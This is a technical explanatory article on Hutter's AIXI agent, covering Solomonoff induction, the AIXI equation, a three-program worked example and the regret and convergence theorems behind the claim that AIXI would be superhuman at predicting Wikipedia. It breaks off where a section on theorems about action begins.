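# AIXI and the claim that it would be superhuman if trained on all of Wikipedia

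## What AIXI is and what the claim says

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It combines two older theories, Solomonoff induction and sequential decision theory. Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence will continue by considering every computer program that could have produced the part seen so far. Sequential decision theory deals with choosing actions whose consequences unfold over many steps. An AIXI agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It treats every computable world as possible, gives more weight to simpler ones, and at each step takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so people use it as an ideal to compare real systems with, rather than as a design for one. The "XI" is the Greek letter ξ, the symbol for the weighted mixture of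 possible worlds.

One claim about AIXI is that it would be superhuman if trained on all of Wikipedia. AIXI has no training phase in the usual sense, so assessing the claim first requires working out what AIXI would do with an encyclopedia. "Superhuman" could also refer to predicting text, working out facts about the world, or acting in the world, and evidence for one of these abilities is not necessarily evidence for the others.

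### The agent and its environment

In each cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$ and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. Rewards can be rare. In chess, the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in all other cycles. The loop ends after $m$ cycles, the agent's lifetime. The actions and percepts up to a given moment form the history. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, and AIXI is one particular policy.

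The environment is everything the agent interacts with, such as a chessboard, the weather and other people. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes all of it as a single Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with a one-way input tape, a one-way output tape and some internal working tapes. The agent's actions arrive on the input tape, and the machine writes observations and rewards on the output tape.

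In this set-up, the environment may respond to the entire history and not just to the latest action. Many methods in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards) instead assume that a description of the current state is enough. AIXI's generality is useful for reading an encyclopedia, where a sentence can depend on another a million words earlier. As Cole Wyeth explains in *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, Hutter also supplies the agent's actions to the environment program as an extra input. The program therefore only has to model how the world responds to the actions, and doesn't have to account for why the agent took them.

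### Programs as hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are computer programs. Each program takes the actions so far as input and outputs percepts, and AIXI permanently rules out any program whose output differs anywhere from the percepts in its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes this kind of learning as a narrowing, in which the agent admits every possible environment "at birth" and each new piece of data leaves it with a smaller class of environments that fit.

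Hutter applies this strict rule to noisy worlds, where even a correct theory gets individual observations wrong, by treating a noisy environment as a mixture of deterministic ones. For example, a coin-tossing environment is a mixture of programs that each contain one definite list of tosses. Each toss eliminates half of the remaining lists.

But elimination alone can't produce predictions, because infinitely many programs fit any finite history. One prints the history followed by endless zeros, another follows it with endless ones, and a third continues with the digits of pi. The agent needs a way to choose among the remaining programs, and AIXI gives more weight to shorter ones.

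The length of a program gives a measure of how much structure there is in a piece of data. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program ("print 01 half a million times"). A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because there is no pattern to exploit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

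$$K(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and $U$ is the reference universal Turing machine, a fixed machine that can run any program. The definition extends from strings to environments, so $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies environment $\nu$.

The reliance on a reference machine bothers many people at first. Ian Televan, a commenter on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), asks why the idea doesn't depend on the choice of compiler. He points out that there are as many binary strings as binary programs to encode them, so even a perfectly economical language saves nothing on average. He is right about the average, and fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than themselves, because there aren't enough short programs.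 Using Solomonoff induction means betting that the agent's experience is among the few compressible strings.

Any universal machine can imitate any other by putting an interpreter in front of the program, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most the length of that interpreter. A 10,000-bit interpreter hardly matters for a text of a billion bytes, but for programs of four or five bits it would outweigh any difference in their lengths.

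### The universal prior and Solomonoff's distribution

The universal prior favors short programs by giving a program of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$, so each additional bit halves the weight. This weight is the probability that a sequence of fair coin tosses, fed to the machine in place of a program, begins with that specific program.

Now ask for the chance that the output of this coin-fed machine begins with some string $x$. That is Solomonoff's distribution, $M$:

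$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star means that the output starts with $x$ and may then continue in any way. (The sum leaves out programs that merely add surplus bits to one it already contains.) Predicting the next symbol $b$ is then a matter of division:

$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

The predicted probability that $b$ comes next is the weight on programs that produce $x$ and then $b$, divided by the weight on all programs that produce $x$. This method of prediction is called Solomonoff induction. Nobody has to design features, choose a statistical model or decide in advance what sort of pattern to look for.

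$M$ is not quite a probability distribution, because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. The weight on those programs isn't assigned to any next symbol. When the symbols are an agent's percepts, the lack of further output can be interpreted as the agent's death, an idea that comes up in the discussion under Wyeth's post.

There is another way to set up the same thing, and the literature on AIXI moves back and forth between the two. In place of deterministic programs one can take probability distributions as the hypotheses. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives this version as

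$$\xi_U = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu$$

where each $\nu$ is a (possibly incomplete) probability distribution that a computer can approximate from below. The two versions agree up to a constant factor when the task is predicting a sequence. A small calculation shows why they should. Suppose that $c$ bits are enough to instruct the machine to copy whatever follows to its output. Those $c$ bits followed by $x$ itself are a program for $x$, and that program contributes $2^{-c} \times 2^{-\ell(x)}$ to $M(x)$. But $2^{-\ell(x)}$ is the probability of $x$ under a fair coin. So the fair coin was already inside $M$ as a hypothesis, with weight $2^{-c}$, even though every program in the sum is deterministic. The constant factor does little harm either. A factor of $2^{20}$ costs a predictor at most twenty bits in total, however long the sequence.

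AIXI needs a version in which actions matter. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the mixture environment as

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

The double bar means "given that the agent takes these actions", and $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$, for which AIXI uses $2^{-K(\nu)}$. After a history, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's prior weight by the probability it gave to the percepts received, then rescales the results to sum to one. AIXI is the optimal policy in $\xi$. It is therefore Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward under this prior, although another policy may earn more reward in the real environment.

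### The equation

Hutter writes the whole agent in one line. In a slightly more compact notation, with $e$ for an observation and its reward together and $a_{1:m}$ for all the actions from cycle 1 to cycle $m$, the line is:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

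The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The sum on the far right is calculated for one complete life, which consists of every action and percept from cycle 1 to cycle $m$. The past part of this life is the real history and the rest is imaginary. The sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs $q$ that output exactly these percepts when $U$ runs them on these actions. The result measures how plausible it is that these actions would be followed by these percepts. It is large if many short programs produce the percepts and tiny if only long ones do.

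The bracket adds up the rewards $r_i$ that the agent would collect in this life from now until the end. It leaves out rewards from earlier cycles because the agent can no longer change them. Multiplying the bracket by the plausibility gives this life's contribution to the average.

The rest of the formula is an alternating chain of sums and maxima. Each $\sum_{e}$ averages over the percepts that the environment might return in a given cycle, and each $\max_a$ picks the best action in that cycle. The innermost pair belongs to the last cycle, $m$, and the calculation works backwards from there to the present, where $\arg\max$ picks the action that maximizes the value of the expression that follows. AIXI takes that action, receives a real percept, and repeats the whole calculation with $k+1$ in place of $k$.

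The maxima and sums alternate so that each future action can depend on the percepts before it but not on later ones. If all the maxima came before the sums, the agent would commit now to a fixed list of actions, and if all the sums came first, it would choose its actions knowing percepts that haven't arrived yet. Hutter compares the calculation to minimax in game-playing programs, except that it averages over the environment's replies where a chess program would use the opponent's best move.

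The formula doesn't divide the weights by their total. The total weight of the programs that fit the history is the same for every action the agent considers, so dividing by it wouldn't change the ranking of actions.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of cycles left. An agent with two possible actions, four possible percepts and ten cycles left has $8^{10}$, or a little over a billion, futures to consider, and each requires an infinite sum over programs. Someone has to choose only the sets of actions and percepts, the machine $U$ and the lifetime $m$. The equation then determines every action the agent will take, except when actions tie.

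### An example with three programs

Suppose that only three programs exist, with lengths of 3, 4 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, which add up to 7/32. Dividing each by the total gives starting probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

The agent acts once and receives its first percept, which differs from the output of the 3-bit program. That program is ruled out, although it had been the most probable. The other two programs both fit the percept and keep their ratio of two to one, so their probabilities rise to 2/3 and 1/3. In the next cycle the agent must choose between actions A and B. One of the remaining programs predicts a reward for A, and the other predicts a reward for B.

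| Program | Weight | At the start | After the first percept | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/7 | 0 | none (refuted) | none (refuted) |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 2/7 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/7 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Action A has an expected reward of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3. Action B has an expected reward of 1/3, so the agent chooses A.

If the example has two cycles left instead of one, the alternation of sums and maxima lets the agent choose its second action after seeing the first reward. Suppose it plays A first. If it receives 1, the 5-bit program is ruled out, so it plays A again and ends with 2. If it receives 0, the 4-bit program is ruled out, so it switches to B and ends with 1. The expected total is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. If the agent had to settle both actions in advance, its best plan would be A twice, with an expected total of 4/3. The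 difference of 1/3 is the value of learning from the first action. AIXI has no separate module for curiosity or experiment, and information has value to it only through the higher rewards that the information makes possible later.

The example also shows that a Bayes-optimal choice can be wrong. If the real environment is the 5-bit program, A was the wrong choice, and the agent made it only because the two programs differ in length by one bit. Another reference machine could have reversed the two lengths, and the agent would then have chosen B. AIXI's optimality is always relative to a prior, and this effect is largest when there are only two hypotheses, as there are here.

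### Where the model comes from

Ray Solomonoff published his theory of prediction in 1964, and in 1965 Andrey Kolmogorov arrived at the complexity measure now named after him. The planning half of AIXI comes from Richard Bellman's 1957 equation for sequential decisions. Hutter credits Ockham, Epicurus, Turing, Bayes, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Bellman for the ingredients. He includes Epicurus for the advice never to discard a hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham for the preference for simple ones. Hutter's own step was to replace the known environment in Bellman's equation with Solomonoff's mixture over unknown ones. He introduced AIXI in a 2000 paper and worked out the theory at length in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He published a textbook with David Quarel and Elliot Catt in 2024.

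Researchers still use AIXI as a reference point, although the systems people build look nothing like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls it a theoretical gold standard for a single agent that learns from rewards, because its hypotheses cover (arguably) the most general class of environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, with human-level systems as an intermediate stage. Variants also continue to appear, such as the agent proposed in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, which applies the same kind of mixture as AIXI, but to predictions of its own future rewards rather than to models of the environment.

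### What the claim says

Many people who know AIXI believe it would be enormously powerful. Yudkowsky (2015), a writer on the risks of advanced AI, estimates that AIXI could, to a first approximation, solve every ordinary problem that a human being or an intergalactic civilisation could solve, and says that if it existed "it'd be something that could tear apart a god like tinfoil". In the same passage he says that the model isn't realistic and compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics exercise. His estimate is about AIXI in general and doesn't specify what data it would be given, which matters a great deal because AIXI starts with none.

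Hutter describes AIXI as "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world. If it controlled a humanoid robot, he says, it would have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch, and without a teacher to guide it at first it would run out of battery. Wikipedia seems an obvious source of what it lacks. Hutter calls the encyclopedia a good snapshot of human knowledge and says that the ultimate compressor of it would have to be "really smart". The claim about AIXI goes further than that remark, which is about a compressor.

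In the simplest reading of "trained on Wikipedia", AIXI receives the text as observations, one byte per cycle, with a reward of zero each time, and its actions have no effect on what it receives. After the last byte, only the programs that reproduce the entire text remain, and they share all the weight. Training only adds Wikipedia to AIXI's history, which it keeps in full, so there are no parameters to adjust and no second pass over the data.

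The comparison with humans also needs a baseline. The claim might be about an average reader, the best expert in each field, or humanity's institutions. Genewein and colleagues use the last of these, setting the threshold for superintelligence at a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A human reader also comes to Wikipedia with a body, a childhood and a brain that evolved in this world. Hutter says that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and would likely do so better than other agents, but he is comparing it with "unbiased" agents. People are heavily biased in his sense, and their biases mostly suit the world they live in. A reader with the right biases could conceivably learn more from a limited text than an agent that starts by treating every computable universe as possible.

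With that in place, the claim has three readings.

On the weakest reading, AIXI would be better than humans at predicting text. Log loss measures this as the number of bits a predictor needs to encode what actually came next. A predictor that gave the next character a probability of 1/2 needs one bit, and one that gave it a probability of 1/1024 needs ten. On further text of the same kind, AIXI's total would be lower than any person's. This reading depends only on Solomonoff's distribution and doesn't involve rewards or actions.

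The mechanism is also clearest on this reading. Say that some regularity of English takes 200 bits to write into a program and saves 3 bits on each of 10,000 occurrences. A program that includes it is 29,800 bits shorter than one that doesn't, so it has $2^{29{,}800}$ times the weight. The same arithmetic applies to a regularity of grammar, geography or chemistry, provided that it appears in the text often enough to save more bits than it takes to write. However, Hutter reports that when he wrote, there were proofs only of weak and limited results supporting the natural expectation that AIXI, as an agent rewarded for correct predictions, is also an optimal predictor.

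The middle reading is that AIXI would infer facts about the world that human readers of the same text miss. For example, two articles that nobody has read side by side might jointly imply the cause of a disease. Good text prediction doesn't guarantee this, because Wikipedia records what its editors wrote, and where they share a mistake, the best predictor will predict the mistake. The agent might also represent the truth if the shortest program that reproduces the text models both the world and the editors, but showing that it does would take a further argument.

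There is also a limit to what any intelligence can infer from data that lacks the necessary information. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of a man who says that he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No mind, however intelligent, could tell from this whether the third is male or female. More context might supply the answer (the essay suggests family photographs on Facebook), and Wikipedia contains an extraordinarily large amount of context. So whether this reading holds depends as much on Wikipedia as on AIXI, and in particular on how many unstated facts can be inferred from the text.

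On the strongest reading, AIXI would act better than humans at tasks such as running a company, curing a disease or winning a war. Yudkowsky's estimate is about this kind of power. It depends on actions and rewards, the parts of AIXI's definition that text prediction doesn't need, and Wikipedia supplies neither. Wikipedia describes the effects of many human actions, but not what happens when this agent sends signal 17 through its output channel. If every reward was zero while the agent read, its history also contains no example of what earns a nonzero reward.

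Rewards may be the easier of the two to replace. A participant in the discussion under Wyeth's post calls the reward-seeking formulation "a product of its time" and says that a wide class of other goals would fit into the same framework. With a different goal, the agent would still have to learn what its actions do, either by acting or by finding a program that explains Wikipedia and also happens to describe the agent's own situation.

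## What the theorems about prediction imply for Wikipedia

Mathematicians have proved much more about how well AIXI would predict text than about what it would infer or how it would act. Their main result guarantees that, on any text, AIXI's predictor has almost as low a log loss as the best predictor that fits into a short computer program. Whether this makes AIXI superhuman at predicting Wikipedia depends on a few numbers, mainly the length of the program needed to describe a human reader.

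### Dominance

The mixture $\xi$ adds up the predictions of every hypothesis $\nu$, each multiplied by its weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

$$\xi(x) \;\ge\; 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

This property is called dominance. If another predictor takes 20 bits to specify and gives some text a probability of $2^{-1000}$, the mixture gives it at least $2^{-1020}$.

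A predictor's total log loss on a text depends only on the probability it gave to the text as a whole. For example, a predictor that gave three successive symbols the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 has losses of 1, 2 and 1 bits. The product of the probabilities is 1/16, and $-\log_2(1/16)$ is 4, the sum of the losses. So the total loss is $L(\nu, x) = -\log_2 \nu(x)$, and taking $-\log_2$ of both sides of the dominance inequality gives

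$$L(\xi, x) \;\le\; L(\nu, x) + K(\nu)$$

The regret against $\nu$ is at most $K(\nu)$ bits, however long the text is. Solomonoff's distribution $M$ satisfies the same bound up to an additive constant, because it agrees with $\xi$ up to a constant factor. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* gives a bound for $M$ with no unspecified constant. That bound is the length of the code for a machine that turns random bits into samples from $\nu$.

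Bayes' rule shows why the regret is bounded. Each bit by which the rival outperforms the mixture doubles the rival's share of the total weight. That share starts at $2^{-K(\nu)}$ and can't exceed 1, so the rival can outperform the mixture by at most $K(\nu)$ bits in total.

The same argument applies to AIXI's mixture, which includes actions, because that mixture behaves as a sequence predictor when the agent's actions have no effect on the text it receives.

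### Why the bound holds for one fixed file

In the derivation, $x$ is just a string. The algebra involves no average over the texts that might have existed and no assumption about how this one came about, so it holds even if an adversary wrote the text.

Wikipedia is a single text, and nobody knows of a probability distribution that it was sampled from. Thousands of people wrote it, copied from each other, reverted each other's edits and ran bots over the result. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, distinguishes two desirable properties of a universal predictor. Reliability means that its predictions converge to the right probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. Optimality means that it does about as well as any computable predictor on any data. Because optimality requires no assumption about where the data came from, it applies directly to Wikipedia.

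Sterkenburg objects that the universal predictor isn't itself computable. If people can only ever use computable predictors, then they can't use the method that competes with all of them. He concludes that the attempt to define a universal prediction method fails. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the theory as a method, but less serious for the claim about Wikipedia, which is about what AIXI would do if it existed.

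### What a computable source would add

Solomonoff published a second theorem in 1978, and this one does assume that the data are a random sample from some computable distribution $\mu$. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, states it for a sequence of bits. Let $S_t$ be the expected squared difference between the probability that $\xi$ gives to a 0 at position $t$ and the probability that $\mu$ gives to it. Then

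$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} S_t \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The proof uses dominance again. The sum of the squared errors is at most half the expected natural logarithm of $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$, and by dominance that ratio is at most $2^{K(\mu)}$.

The log-loss bound compares the mixture only with its rivals, so if every short rival predicts badly, the mixture may too. The convergence theorem compares it with the true probabilities and shows that the infinite sum of its errors is finite. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero, and the mixture must eventually predict about as well as the source allows. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states a stronger result, that $M$ "merges strongly" with every computable distribution, which means that its forecasts of the entire future converge, not just those of the next symbol.

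If a one-megabyte program describes the source, the right-hand side of the theorem is about 2.8 million. Spread over the 8 billion bits of a billion-byte text, that allows an average squared error of at most 0.00035, or a typical error of just under two percentage points per bit. The theorem doesn't specify when the errors occur, so they could cluster where the text turns to a new subject.

But it is unclear what $\mu$ would be for Wikipedia. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) lists three candidates when many sources seem possible at the outset: the weighted mixture of them all, the one that turns out to fit best, or a distribution that puts all its probability on the sequence that actually occurred. The last choice always works, but $K(\mu)$ is then roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the whole text, which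 makes the theorem's allowance so large that it has little to do with learning. The paper also notes that nothing we know guarantees that the process behind our observations is simple.

The assumption of a computable source also matters when a predictor must name the next symbol rather than assign probabilities. *The New AI* reports a result by Hutter that, with a computable source, the number of wrong guesses by Solomonoff's predictor is essentially bounded by the number that any other predictor makes. Without that assumption, there is no such guarantee for a fixed sequence. Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument from 1963 gives a counterexample, a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one the predictor considers more likely. The predictor guesses every bit wrong, while one of the two trivial predictors "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time.

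The log-loss bound still holds on this perverse sequence. A fair-coin predictor loses exactly one bit per symbol, so the universal predictor's total loss can exceed one bit per symbol only by a constant. It must therefore give the correct symbol a probability close to one half nearly always. Each of those predictions counts as a mistake but adds barely more than one bit to the total. Wikipedia is surely not such a sequence, since constructing one requires knowing the predictor's own incomputable probabilities. Still, the guarantee that holds without assumptions applies only to the predictor's probabilities and doesn't limit how many of its guesses are wrong.

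### The bound on enwik9

Enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 dump of English Wikipedia, is a standard text for testing compression programs. A predictor that assigns equal probability to every possible byte loses 8 bits per byte on it, or 8 billion bits in total. Applying the bound requires choosing a rival predictor and assuming a size for it.

The rival predictor could be a one-megabyte learning program that starts with no stored weights (the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns). It reads the file from the beginning, predicts each byte before reading it, and adjusts itself as it goes. One megabyte is 8 million bits, and marking the program's end takes about 45 more bits with a simple code for the length. The regret is therefore at most about 8 million bits plus the constant for the reference machine. Over a billion bytes, that is 0.008 bits per byte. If the rival needs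 one bit per byte, AIXI's predictor needs at most about 1.008.

This rival could be very powerful, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the length of a program but not on its running time or memory use. A one-megabyte program can create a neural network with a trillion weights, fill it with pseudo-random numbers, and retrain it from scratch on everything read so far before predicting each byte. It could also try thousands of network designs and keep the best, and the bound would still apply.

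A network that arrives already trained is a different matter, because its weights are part of its description.

| Rival (assumed) | Allowance in bits | Allowance per byte of enwik9 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning program of 1 MB, no stored weights | 8 million | 0.008 |
| 100 million stored weights of 16 bits | 1.6 billion | 1.6 |
| 500 million stored weights of 16 bits | 8 billion | 8 |
| 1 trillion stored weights of 16 bits | 16 trillion | 16,000 |

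For a model with 500 million weights, the allowance is as long as the file. For larger models the bound is uninformative, because Solomonoff's predictor includes the hypothesis that each bit is a fair coin flip, and so never uses many more bits than the file contains. For a model with a trillion weights, the allowance is $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, 2,000 times the length of the file. The text would have to be 1.6 quadrillion bytes long to reduce that allowance to 0.01 bits per byte.

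AIXI could still do as well as a trained model or better, because the allowance is only an upper bound on its regret, and the actual regret could be tiny or even negative. But some allowance is unavoidable, because a program that contains enwik9 and outputs it has a log loss of zero, and no predictor without prior access to the file could match that.

Averaging over a model's weights sometimes gives a tighter bound on $M$'s loss than storing them. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* considers a learner that starts with a probability distribution over all possible settings of its weights and updates it by Bayes' rule. On every string, $M$'s loss exceeds this learner's loss by at most a fixed number of bits for describing the model. If the data are also independent samples from one source, and some technical conditions hold, $M$'s loss comes within that constant plus about $\lambda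 \log_2 n$ bits of the loss of the best single setting of the weights, where $n$ is the number of samples and $\lambda$ measures the model's effective complexity. In well-behaved statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights, so for a million weights and a billion samples, the $\lambda \log_2 n$ term is about 15 million bits. Successive bytes of an encyclopedia are far from independent, so only the comparison with the Bayesian learner applies to Wikipedia as it stands.

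### How long a program is a human reader?

Using the bound to compare AIXI with a person requires the person's $K$, which assumes that a program could reproduce the person's predictions. The physical Church–Turing thesis implies that one could, because it holds that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process.

Nobody knows how long the shortest such program is, but a crude estimate is possible. An adult brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between its cells. At one bit per synapse, a snapshot of the brain takes $10^{14}$ bits, which is 12,500 times the length of enwik9. If the program needed that many bits, the bound would be as uninformative as it is for a program that stores a trillion weights.

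One could instead describe the person by their origins, as the one-megabyte program describes a network by how it learns. A human genome has about three billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits at two bits each, before any compression. The genome alone would allow a regret of 6 bits per byte. The program would also need everything the person has seen and heard since birth, because people learn to read from experience.

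Most of what a brain contains, such as the memory of a particular kitchen, is almost useless for predicting an encyclopedia. The useful parts are knowledge of English, of how people write, and of the facts that the articles report. Suppose that a program with only a person's knowledge of these things could predict Wikipedia as well as the person does. If the program took up 10 megabytes, the allowance would be 0.08 bits per byte, and AIXI would be guaranteed to come close to human performance. At 100 megabytes, the allowance would be 0.8 bits per byte, which could be most of what a good predictor needs for the whole file. These sizes are invented for illustration, but the conclusion depends on the program's actual size, and the theorem doesn't determine the size.

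### When the reference machine matters

Switching to another reference machine can raise the predictor's loss on a text by at most the length of an interpreter between the two machines. For enwik9, a one-megabyte interpreter would add at most 0.008 bits per byte. But on a single article of 5,000 bytes, an interpreter of only 10,000 bits could add up to 2 bits per byte.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists usually treat the choice of universal machine as largely insignificant because they only prove results that hold for every such machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice, but this may take more data than Wikipedia contains. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter that a sufficiently poor machine makes the error bounds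 arbitrarily large.

It is easy to construct a universal machine that makes a predictor start out almost certain that the world is random noise. Suppose the machine normally skips its input up to the first zero and copies everything after that to its output, but if the input begins with ten billion ones, it runs the rest as a program. The machine is universal because it can run any program that follows those ten billion ones. But when coin tosses supply the input, the machine will almost certainly just copy coin tosses to its output, so a predictor based on it initially assigns almost all its probability to random noise.

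Suppose a good predictor needs 1 bit per byte of Wikipedia, where the fair coin needs 8. Each byte then provides 7 bits of evidence against the coin, and the predictor needs 10 billion bits to overcome the password. The billion bytes of enwik9 provide only 7 billion, so after reading them all, this AIXI still gives every bit a probability of about one half. Its predictions would suddenly become excellent some 430 million bytes later.

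Nobody would choose this machine on purpose, but the definition of AIXI doesn't exclude it. The claim about Wikipedia therefore needs an extra condition, that the reference machine is a reasonable one, and "reasonable" has no agreed mathematical definition. (For an agent that acts, a bad machine can have further consequences, because the agent's own choices affect which evidence it receives.)

### Regret as prior knowledge

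In a September 2026 paper, Ebtekar, Hutter and a third author address both the enormous $K$ of an experienced rival and the arbitrary choice of machine.

The "no free lunch" theorems show that a learner with no initial bias can't learn. Suppose an unknown function maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to the same set, and an observer learns that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values at 0. An observer who guesses that 0 maps to 0 already had a preference for simple rules. Past experience can't justify that preference either, because predicting that it will keep working is another learning problem of the same kind.

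So AIXI's preference for short programs is also an assumption, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues address this by considering how accessible a piece of information is to a given observer. A pointer to the text of *Hamlet* could be the full text, a compressed file, a download command or, for someone who has memorised the play, its title. The shortest pointer that works depends on what the observer already has. They represent everything the observer has as a string $q$ that all of the predictor's programs can read. An observer who prefers a certain programming language can put an interpreter for it in $q$, and then needs only a short pointer to choose that language.

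Call the resulting predictor $M^q$, and let $\mu_p$ be a rival with code $p$, where $p$ includes any stored weights. The mutual information $MI^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that the universal predictor would save on the text $x$ if its programs could read $p$ as well as $q$. In other words, it measures what the rival's code reveals about the text beyond what the background already does. The main theorem is

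$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) + c$$

where $c$ depends only on the reference machine. The proof is short. If the programs can read $p$, a fixed short program can run the rival, so the universal predictor with access to $p$ is at most $c$ bits worse than the rival. Taking $p$ away then costs the mutual information, by definition.

This bound is never much worse than the older one and can be much better. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a learning program that stores infinitely many random bits. Its complexity is infinite, so the older bound is useless. But the random bits contain no information about the text, so the mutual information is small.

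The same reasoning applies to the trillion stored weights. Of their 16 trillion bits, only the part that helps with Wikipedia counts. If the model was trained on Wikipedia, this part could still be large, possibly close to everything that $M$ would have to learn from the file. The rival would then have a real advantage, but only because it had already seen the text it was being tested on. If both sides get the same background, most of the advantage disappears. A second theorem in the paper shows that a short program can't create information about a text that was missing from the background, even with random numbers. So if $q$ contains the data that the network learned from, a short program can rerun the training, and the finished weights add very little.

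A human reader's background would be their genes, upbringing and education. An AIXI that had all of this in $q$ would be at most slightly worse than the person at predicting text, if a short program could reconstruct the person's way of predicting from it. An AIXI that has only Wikipedia lacks this background, so the theorem doesn't rule out the person predicting better by as much as the background helps.

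Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that no realistic alternative predicts substantially better than $M^q$. They reach this conclusion by assuming the physical Church–Turing thesis and treating the design of a predictor as a process that adds very little new code to what is already available. Their theorem doesn't supply the missing number for a human reader, because this kind of mutual information is incomputable and the paper doesn't estimate it for a person. It does clarify that the relevant quantity is how much a person already knows about what Wikipedia contains, rather than the size of their brain.

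### What is proved about predicting text

These bounds limit how far AIXI can fall behind, but they don't directly show that it outperforms anyone, so the claim that it would be superhuman needs an additional argument.

Any computer program can provide that step. Suppose a one-megabyte learning program predicts enwik9 better than human readers do, by more than 0.008 bits per byte plus the constant for the reference machine. AIXI's predictor can trail the program by at most that amount, so it must beat the human readers too. A compressed file works the same way. If someone compresses enwik9 into an archive of 125 megabytes, including the program that unpacks it, the archive is itself a program of a billion bits that prints the text. AIXI's predictor needs at most those billion bits plus the constant, or about 1 bit per byte. If people need more than that, AIXI is superhuman at predicting this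 file, and the proof doesn't use the human $K$. Compression records and tests of human readers can therefore settle the question for a particular text.

This argument covers a complete text, with AIXI starting from nothing on the first byte. The claim is about an AIXI that has finished Wikipedia and goes on to something new, and there the guarantee is weaker. Let $h$ be Wikipedia and $y$ the new text. The bound applies to the two together, which leaves the following allowance for the new part:

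$$L(\xi, y \mid h) - L(\nu, y \mid h) \;\le\; K(\nu) + L(\nu, h) - L(\xi, h)$$

If the rival predicted Wikipedia better than AIXI did, the most AIXI can lose to it on the new text is less than $K(\nu)$ bits. If AIXI was better by 100 million bits, it could do worse than the rival on the new text by 100 million bits plus $K(\nu)$ without contradicting the theorem. For a new article of 10,000 bytes, even the 8 million bits of the one-megabyte program come to 800 bits per byte, so the theorem guarantees nothing about AIXI's predictions there.

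The right-hand side also equals $-\log_2$ of the rival's share of the weight after Wikipedia. A hypothesis with an eighth of the weight can therefore beat AIXI by at most 3 bits in total on all later text, so AIXI will predict new articles nearly as well as the programs that best explained the old ones. A human reader with an enormous $K$ is unlikely to be among those programs.

Ebtekar and colleagues discuss getting a separate guarantee for each new text by treating the earlier text as background $q$ and starting the prediction afresh. But a predictor that starts afresh must leave some probability for exceptions to patterns that the earlier text has already established. After a long run of zeros, it still gives a 1 some fixed minimum probability, while a predictor that treats the zeros as its history gives a 1 less and less probability. AIXI treats everything it has read as history. It has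 the better guarantee over its whole lifetime, but no theorem here shows that it would beat a well-read person at predicting the first article it reads after Wikipedia.

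## What the theorems about action guarantee

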